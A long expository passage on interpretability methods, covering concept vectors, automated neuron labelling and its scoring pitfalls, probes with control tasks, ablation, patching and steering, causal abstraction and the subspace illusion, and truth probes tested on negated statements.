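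The researchers then calculated how a small step along v would change the network's score for a class such as "zebra":

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's list of activations for image x, h is the zebra score as a function of those activations, and ∇h is the gradient of h. The final score, TCAV, is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. It reflects the network's output as well as its input, but it covers only the effect of very small changes in the activations.

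Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and reject the concept unless its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes unstable vectors, but a stable vector can still represent the wrong concept. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection, so a vector labelled "basketball" may represent "orange" instead.

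### Language models as labellers

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI removed the need to choose the concepts in advance. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 read passages along with a GPT-2 neuron's activation on each token, and write an explanation. GPT-4 then used the explanation alone to simulate the neuron, predicting an activation pₜ for each token t. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations aₜ:

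r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(pₜ − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are averages. The score is 1 if predicted and real activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. In its announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted, OpenAI said that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote.

Simulation requires a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses simpler yes-or-no tasks. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with some words marked and determines whether the label fits them. For a label about the tight end position in American football, it should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked.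 For images, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has GPT-5.6-Terra predict which of two pictures activates a feature more, with five pairs for each of 1,000 features. This tests whether a label predicts how strongly a feature activates, as well as whether it activates.

Typical labels score above chance but far from perfectly. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for about 250 features of the small model Pythia 160M on four collections of text. Average detection scores ranged from 0.655 to 0.688, where 0.5 is chance, and average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705.

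The averages were fairly steady, but the scores of individual features were not. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. Across new random draws of examples from the same collection, this share was 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation. The ten best features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. Rewording the label affected simulation and detection scores much less, but fuzzing scores were unreliable even then. An interpreter relying on a particular feature should therefore score its label on several draws and report the spread.

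The way test passages are cropped can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for dictionary features. Neuronpedia had cropped 91% of the active passages so that the strongest activation was on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

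Chen had to reconstruct the positions of the marks from the website's code. With marks placed at random in the inactive passages, the rule scored 0.880 and was no longer clearly ahead of the language models. Another rule, which only counts marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969. The language models seldom followed the middle-token cue in the few cases where it conflicted with the right answer. Their scores may therefore reflect the labels, but these tests can't establish that.

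To remove the cue, Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random points and had a commercial model, Jev, simulate 49 features. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels swapped between features, while the best rule based on position alone reached 0.015. The labels therefore carry information about when the features are active, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

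### Words the model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take labels from the model's own vocabulary. For each token, a language model maintains a list of activations that every layer reads and adds to, and the final version determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to this list at layer ℓ and position t affects the final list at the same and later positions t′. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

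J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

The Jacobian lens multiplies the current activations by J, rescales the result, and applies W, the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that these activations, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to say now or later. Each row of WJ is a direction labeled with a word.

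In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through, "orange" ranked first in the readings at a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. Across many trials, the target concept almost never appeared when the instructions didn't mention it. It still appeared on some trials when the model was told to ignore it, and merely mentioning it could prime it almost as strongly as explicitly asking the model to focus on it. A word in the readings may therefore reflect only that the prompt mentioned it. Replacing one word's direction with another's often changed what the model said it was thinking of.

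The lens misses much of what a model represents. In its basic form, it covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied a suitable one, but "adjective" didn't appear in the readings until they asked it to name the part of speech. The model had used the grammatical information without being disposed to name it, so a word's absence from the readings doesn't show that the model isn't representing the concept.

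These labels also mean something different from those of Bills and colleagues. "Panic" in the readings means that the activations dispose the model to say "panic". That fits a panicking character, a worried user or a situation that people often describe that way, so the interpreter still has to check when the word appears.

### Labels that change with the dataset

A label can work well on the texts that suggested it and fail on others. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. In text from Wikipedia, they were about events on particular dates. In novels, they were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

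The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron most or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and only 14% of the random sets. But neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that random directions in activation space produced patterns as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases. Superposition would lead us to expect neurons with several meanings, but it doesn't explain this result. They suggest that each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and that similar sentences lie close together within it. If so, the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be close together and share a topic. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak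 evidence for a label, even on a single dataset.

Network dissection gave the opposite result for random directions. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's axes, 80% fewer concepts matched a unit, although the rotated layer carried the same information. Both the networks and the tests differed. Annotators who look for any pattern in ten sentences will find one more easily than a procedure that compares a unit with fixed concepts across a whole dataset, including places where the concept is present but the unit is inactive.

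Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. Some directions are more consistent across datasets than others. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of one BERT neuron rose. A lower score on new data doesn't always refute a label, since a feature for legal text will rarely activate on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found unstable scores between two general collections of web text, which specialised features are unlikely to explain.

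### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed because of its own training rather than what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, another early language model. High accuracy could mean that ELMo encodes grammar, or that the probe recognises individual words and has memorised which ones are usually nouns.

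Their remedy is a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might have tag 7 in every sentence. There is no grammar in these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

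| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

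*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random tags comes entirely from the probe itself. Activations encode which word is present, and a probe can use that information to predict the random tags. The paper's own probe reached 74% on random tags and so appeared the least selective, although other tests in the paper indicated the reverse. Selectivity is more useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations than as an absolute measure of what a network encodes.

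A control task also has to allow the same shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls, with an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

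### Good scores without use

A label can describe a part's activity accurately even if the network doesn't use the concept. Chen cites work by Heap and colleagues on transformers, the usual design for language models. Automated scores were high even for dictionaries of transformers with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so it cannot have learned to use a direction to represent a concept. Its labels can only describe how differences between texts lead to differences in activations.

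*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-2 XL neurons were active on all and only the texts that fit GPT-4's explanations of them. It also used interventions to test whether each neuron carried the effect of the explanation's concept on the output. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates in the first test and little or no causal effect in the second. Because these explanations described the neurons' activity poorly, the result doesn't show how accurate explanations would do under intervention. If a label has high precision and recall on several datasets, and no rule that ignores the label can score as well, that supports only the claim that the part's activity tracks the concept.

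## Testing by intervention whether the network uses the concept

Researchers test whether later parts of a network depend on a vehicle by changing the vehicle and seeing what happens to the output. The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation fits such experiments best. On his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where the intervention must set X from outside and affect Y only through X. Pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle doesn't cause storms, even though it predicts them well. Similarly, a probe may successfully predict a concept from a direction that has no effect on the network's output.

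Networks suit this kind of experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can change any part of a network very precisely and repeat the experiment exactly. But Woodward's basic condition is easy to meet, since a large enough change to almost any part of a network will alter some output. He also described how some causal relations explain more than others by being more stable, more specific or more proportional.

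### Stability, specificity and proportionality

Suppose an interpreter has labelled a direction "legal text". The word "consideration" usually means thoughtfulness, but in contract law it means what one side gives in return for the other's promise. The network explains the word correctly in both settings, and the interpreter believes that the network uses the direction to choose between the two meanings.

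A causal relation is stable if it still holds when other circumstances change. Raising the direction's activation might make the network use "consideration" in its legal sense in emails but not in novels, or in English but not in French. The direction's role would then depend on something the label leaves out.

A causal relation is specific if different values of the cause go with different values of the effect, and the cause has few other effects. A radio's tuning dial is specific because each position brings in a different station, whereas the on/off switch affects every station alike. For the "legal text" direction, the interpreter should check whether the network favours the legal sense more strongly as the activation rises, and whether it still gets the names and dates in the passage right. If removing the direction makes all the network's answers worse, its effect is general, like that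 of the switch.

A proportional explanation is neither too narrow nor too broad. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. "The card was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. "The card was coloured" is too broad, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue one. The label "legal text" is similarly too broad if contracts activate the direction but statutes don't. An interpreter may also have chosen too large a vehicle, labelling a whole layer when one direction has the same effect, or too small a one, labelling one direction when the effect needs a plane.

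### Ablation, patching and steering

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input number x into three hidden activations, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and computes the output

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The network therefore copies its input to its output through h₃. The table gives the output for an input of 1 after three kinds of intervention on each unit. Ablation sets the unit to zero, patching gives it the value it has when the input is 5, and steering adds 1 to it.

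| Unit | Normal value | Output after ablation | Output after patching | Output after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

A probe could read the input perfectly from h₁, but no intervention on h₁ changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a unit causally disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because it is always zero in normal use but affects the output if changed. Steering h₂ has a larger effect than steering h₃, although the network never uses h₂.

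Ablation tests whether the network needs a vehicle, which is the second of Freiesleben's two conditions. The result depends on what replaces the vehicle's activity. Setting the activity to zero may give the vehicle a value it never otherwise takes, so the network may fail only because its state has become abnormal. Mean ablation instead inserts the vehicle's average activity over many inputs. If those inputs are similar sentences, the average preserves what they share, such as their grammar, and removes what distinguishes them.

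Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use mean ablation as a yardstick. Their test sentences resemble "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small prefers the right name by an average of about 3.3 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of 27 to 1. Let d be this preference. The researchers remove only what a set of features captures in the activations, or keep only that, and calculate

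necessity = 1 − |d(features removed) − d(mean ablation)| / |d(normal) − d(mean ablation)|

sufficiency = d(only features kept) / d(normal).

Suppose mean ablation lowers d to 0.3, removing the features lowers it to 0.9, and keeping only the features gives 2.9. Necessity is then 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.80, and sufficiency is 2.9/3.3, or about 0.88. The researchers also edited the names and their order inside the model. With some sparse autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences, these edits worked about as well as they did with features computed directly from the known names and order.

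The network may use the vehicle even if ablating it has little effect. McGrath and colleagues found that some later components do little in normal use but take over when researchers remove an earlier one. A network may also store the concept in several places.

Activation patching replaces a vehicle's activity with its activity on another input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", stores one component's activations, and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where a landmark is. To patch only a direction v of length one, the researcher changes the activations a on the second input to

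a + (v·a′ − v·a)v,

where a′ are the activations on the first. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

Patching has two advantages over ablation. The inserted value is one the network produced, and the researcher can predict a specific new answer as well as the loss of the old one. But a patch carries over every difference between the two inputs that the patched representation encodes. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum also differ in country, age and material, so a test of one concept needs inputs that differ only in that concept.

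Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the network's activations. If the output changes, this shows only that the direction can affect it. The dormant unit h₂ would pass this test as easily as the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was set to ten times its maximum, a level the model doesn't reach by itself. Results from steering with emotion directions, such as those in Claude Sonnet 4.5, need the same caution. Steering is more informative when the changes stay within the vehicle's normal range and the output changes gradually, because such a result is also evidence about specificity.

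### Four concept tests from 2022

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, by Lovering and Pavlick, was an early attempt to combine several kinds of evidence. They derived four tests from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts and applied them to five image models. The images belonged to 18 invented classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a kind of outline. A "dax", for example, consisted of smooth ovals in a horizontal layout, and a "blick" differed from it only in shape.

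- **Groundedness:** the model's answers should depend on the features that define a class. With pairs of images that differed only in a defining feature, the models were right about 98% of the time. The researchers then gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training images. Pretrained models still reached about 75% on images without this link, where chance was 5.6%.
- **Reusability:** the model should encode "horizontal" in the same way for every class. Probes trained to detect a feature in a few classes were right about 75% of the time on other classes, and did better when they had seen more classes.
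- **Modularity:** removing one feature should leave the others intact. After the researchers ablated layout, probes could mostly still read shape and outline.
- **Causality:** removing a feature should affect the answers that depend on it. With layout ablated, the models should have had to guess between classes that differed only in layout. They remained far above chance, and all five failed the test.

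The reusability and modularity tests measure only what a probe can read, so they support the tracking claim. Two of the tests intervene inside the model, but only the causality test measures the effect on the model's answers, so only that test is relevant to the representation claim.

The failure has at least two explanations. The final classifier may have relied on a separate representation of the whole combination, "horizontal ovals", rather than on its parts. Or the ablation may not have worked, because it removed only the one direction that best separated the layouts, and layout information could have survived elsewhere. Removing more directions damaged every concept. Lovering and Pavlick could not tell which explanation was right, and called for better ways to intervene.

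Earlier studies chose directions by how well a classifier could read the concept from them. Newer methods choose directions by their effect on the network's output, which makes a causal test easier to pass. Much of the later debate is about whether the test has become too easy to pass.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues introduced to interpretability, replaces a single label with a short algorithm and maps each of the algorithm's variables to a state of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a network state always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching variable.

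Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it computes (a + b) + c and that one of its states holds a + b. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network answers 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), a + b is 9. The researcher runs the base input again, but replaces the state with its value from the source. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12. This is an interchange intervention, another name for activation patching, and the algorithm supplies the prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted:

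accuracy = (number of swaps with the predicted answer) / (number of swaps).

The choice of inputs matters even in such a simple case. Here are the answers to expect if the state holds something else:

| What the state holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 0, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 7 |
| b + c | 12 | 10 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |

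The source (4, 5, 6) can't distinguish a + b from b + c, because each of its numbers is three more than the matching number in the base. A researcher who used only such pairs could report 100% accuracy for the wrong variable. The source (4, 0, 9) gives a different answer for each hypothesis in the table.

Both (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) give the right sum for every input, so we can't tell them apart by testing the network's answers. More generally, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Interchange interventions are one way to test these intermediate steps.

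In a real network, the state that holds a + b may be a direction, or several, and the researcher has to find it. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns a reversible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. A swap then has three steps:

1. Compute φ(h) for the base activations and φ(h′) for the source activations.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to a + b in φ(h) with those from φ(h′).
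3. Apply the inverse of φ to the result, and let the network continue from there.

Training adjusts φ so that the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original method, φ can only rotate or reflect the axes, so the variable always occupies a set of straight directions.

### The subspace illusion

A method that searches for directions with the right effect can create a path that the network doesn't use. In the network with three hidden units, the direction v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) points halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Patching the component along v from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1 adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

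Patching along v therefore has the same effect as patching h₃, although v doesn't involve h₃. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which the network normally ignores, and uses it to change h₂, which can influence the output but normally goes unused. Makelov and colleagues call this a subspace illusion.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They looked for a direction that carries the order of the names, first in the MLP block of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and then in the residual stream, the list of activations that all layers read and add to. An earlier study of this task had found that this MLP block contributed little. The table gives the reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

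| What the researchers patched | MLP block | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP block has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. The learned direction depended heavily on those dimensions. The direction in the residual stream did not. Nothing in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for that comparison the researchers removed what three attention heads known to be important for the task don't read. (Attention heads move information between positions in the text.)

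The illusion also affects research on where models store facts. A patch along one direction in an MLP block could make the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the disconnected part of that direction. Makelov and colleagues connect this to Hase and colleagues' finding that editing a fact can work even in layers that don't appear to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the activity produced by inputs will normally overlap with dimensions that don't affect later parts of the network, so the test can wrongly classify a good direction as an illusion. For example, they split the h₃ direction, (0, 0, 1), into a part with no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 to 1 with the remainder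 alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies even h₃ as an illusion.

That result depends on the remainder's length, which is only about 0.45. If we rescale the remainder to length one, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. However, the illusory direction also passes, because in a network with a single output number only one line in the hidden space affects the output. So although the small network shows clearly how the illusion arises, it is a poor test of the method for detecting it.

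Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The direction in the MLP block had an interchange accuracy of at most 4.2%, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own study of the language model Alpaca, accuracy was around 85% even in difficult tests on unfamiliar inputs. Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure for one component, since several components can contribute to the same task, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

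The deeper disagreement is over what counts as a part of the network. Wu and colleagues compare the small network to a formula such as x − x + x, which can be read as copying x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden axes would make the illusory direction look like the real one. But they think the MLP block and the residual stream in GPT-2 do different enough jobs to be treated separately, and such a rotation would have to mix them.

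For the representation claim, I'd give most weight to two of the GPT-2 results.

Patching the whole MLP block carries over whatever the block encodes about the order of the names, but it didn't push the model towards the wrong name. The researchers also found illusory directions after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which cannot encode anything learned about names. Two strong contributions could in principle cancel each other out, but in a block with random weights, this is unlikely to result from the network having learned to use them.

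### Mappings flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Some concepts lie on curves, so a more flexible φ might find variables that straight directions miss. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on φ, practically any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The proof assumes that:

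- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most because together they let the mapping φ do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. If every input produces a distinct internal state, φ can in effect identify the input and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. If every answer is reachable, the inverse of φ can send the swapped coordinates to a state that produces the required answer.

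Sutter and colleagues found that such mappings can also be learned in practice. They used the task with two names and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible φ, accuracy was perfect for randomly initialized models of every size. It was also high for the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. A rotation came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and its accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did.

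This seems to favour rotations, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem with probes, where a powerful classifier can memorise what the network doesn't encode. A researcher may miss a variable that the network uses if φ is simple, or find one that it doesn't use if φ is powerful.

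Testing on new inputs detects only some false results. The flexible mapping had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. But Makelov and colleagues' illusory direction still had its effect on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Restricting the mapping doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

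The researchers used two strategies. In one, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons whose states matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched perfectly in several places. In the other, they started with circuits, subnetworks that compute XOR on their own. Many did so without error, and each allowed several consistent interpretations of its neurons.

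These explanations conflict because they attribute different intermediate steps to the same network, or put the same steps in different places. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism for choosing between levels of description, but it doesn't resolve this conflict, since Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and at the same level.

It is less clear how far the result extends to large models. Two true-or-false inputs allow only four cases and sixteen ordered pairs of base and source, which leaves few ways to tell rival algorithms apart. Adding three numbers allows unlimited pairs, and a single well-chosen pair can distinguish an algorithm that computes a + b from one that computes b + c. But a large network has far more places to look for a match, and nobody can check them all.

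In the responses Méloux and colleagues discuss, a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do it. One who wants to know how the network works could adopt stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence to agree, and may still have to appeal to virtues such as simplicity. The claim that a network represents a concept belongs with the second aim, because it concerns what the network does and not only what an interpreter can make it do.

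### What an intervention must include

To support the claim that a network uses its "legal text" direction to interpret "consideration", a researcher needs passages that distinguish legal text from other things the direction might represent. Contracts are usually formal, so if swapping activations between a contract and a chatty email changes the interpretation, the direction could simply represent formal English. A better test uses a lawyer's casual message about a contract and a formal letter of thanks. If the label is right, activations from the lawyer's message should favor the legal sense of "consideration", and those from the letter should not. The researcher should write down these predictions before making the swaps, and take the inserted values from real passages so that the direction stays within its normal range.

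The experiment also needs questions whose answers should stay the same after the swap, such as who wrote the passage and what day it mentions. If those answers change too, the direction represents more than the labeled concept, or the intervention has disrupted the network in general.

A successful swap shows that the direction can change the answer, but the researcher must also test whether the network normally relies on it. If it does, mean ablation of the direction on ordinary contracts should weaken the legal reading. If the reading doesn't weaken, a backup component may have taken over, which the researcher can check by ablating likely candidates at the same time. Patching the whole component, and then patching the direction without the part that later layers ignore, helps rule out a path that the intervention itself created.

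If an algorithm found the direction, the researcher should repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. This control would have detected the problem with the flexible mappings in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, which scored perfectly on untrained models. The direction should also work on passages with new names, topics and wording, and the researcher should compare its score with the scores of random directions of the same length.

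Even then, the evidence covers only one task. A direction could determine how the network interprets "consideration" but have no effect when the network drafts a clause or works out which court should hear a case. A narrower label, such as "legal sense of an ambiguous word", would then be more proportional. The label "legal text" is justified only if the same direction has the predicted effect across many of the tasks in which it matters whether a text is legal.

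## Choosing between rival labels that fit the same evidence

Two labels can pass all the same tests. Suppose part of an image network responds to photographs of cats and to cat-shaped shadows. One interpreter labels it "cat" and treats its response to shadows as a mistake. Another labels it "cat or cat-shaped shadow", so neither response counts as a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because an interpreter who joins enough alternatives with "or" can fit a label to whatever the part responds to.

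Correlation isn't enough to determine which label is right. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. The cells' activity correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small pieces of texture. If carrying information were enough for representation, the cells would represent all three. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a stricter notion of information, on which a state carries the information that a cat is present only if a cat is present. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a state that represents only what it carries information about in this sense could never misrepresent anything. A probe measures a looser, statistical relation, which allows exceptions but doesn't determine which of them are errors.

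Truth is a useful test case. Several groups of researchers have looked for a direction that represents truth inside a language model, because it could help them detect when the model outputs a statement it represents as false. But many other properties usually go together with truth, and the direction a probe finds may represent one of those instead.

### What truth probes detect

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects, and the probes did well on a subject left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), then added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

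| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, some negations in training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so its accuracy would be about 18%. The probes did better than that but worse than chance. For the last row, the researchers trained new probes on the original versions of the facts and on 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy was still poor. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other property that coincided with truth in the training data.

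Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no true-or-false labels, contrast-consistent search. It gives a probe pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises

L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all pairs. The first term is small if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

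In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, these probes had a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. At layer 60, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for statements with one. A pair with exactly these values has a nearly perfect loss of about 0.001, although the probe has only detected the word "not". Burns and colleagues had reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets, but only 62% for the one model in their study with the same basic design as LLaMA.

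More varied sentences would prevent this shortcut, but many properties besides truth are coherent in the same way. For example, a probe could output the probability that a statement is "true and widely believed" and, for the opposite statement, the probability that the original is "false or not widely believed". These two probabilities would also add up to 1.

### Statements that separate the rivals

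To tell rival labels apart, an interpreter needs statements on which they disagree. These eight cover every combination of three properties:

| | Statement | True | Widely believed | Phrased like an encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Paris is the capital city of France." | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | "Yep, Paris is the capital of France." | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | "In botany, the banana is a berry." | yes | no | yes |
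| 4 | "Funny thing, bananas are berries." | yes | no | no |
| 5 | "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon." | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | "You can totally see the Great Wall from the Moon." | no | yes | no |
| 7 | "Rome is the capital city of France." | no | no | yes |
| 8 | "Nah, the capital of France is Rome." | no | no | no |

A test set of statements like 1 and 8 can't separate the three properties. A set of statements like 1 and 7, which is closer to what researchers have used, rules out "phrased like an encyclopedia" but not "widely believed". With all eight statements, a perfect detector of truth labels every statement correctly as true or false, while a perfect detector of either other property labels only four correctly.

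Combined properties are harder to rule out. As a truth probe, a detector of "true or widely believed" would get only statements 5 and 6 wrong, and a detector of "true and phrased like an encyclopedia" only 2 and 4, so each would score 75%. A probe with that score may therefore be a noisy detector of truth or a perfect detector of something else. To tell which, the interpreter has to look at which statements it gets wrong.

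One response to the disjunction problem is to let a part of the network stand for several things to different degrees. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, calculate how strongly a neuron speaks for each of many propositions. They start with a probability for each possible input, multiply it by e raised to the neuron's activation on that input, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength for a proposition A is then

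½ log (odds of A after reweighting / odds of A before).

The researchers also used these strengths to choose interventions on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For seven of the ten digits, changing 20 neurons made the network output that digit about 60% of the time.

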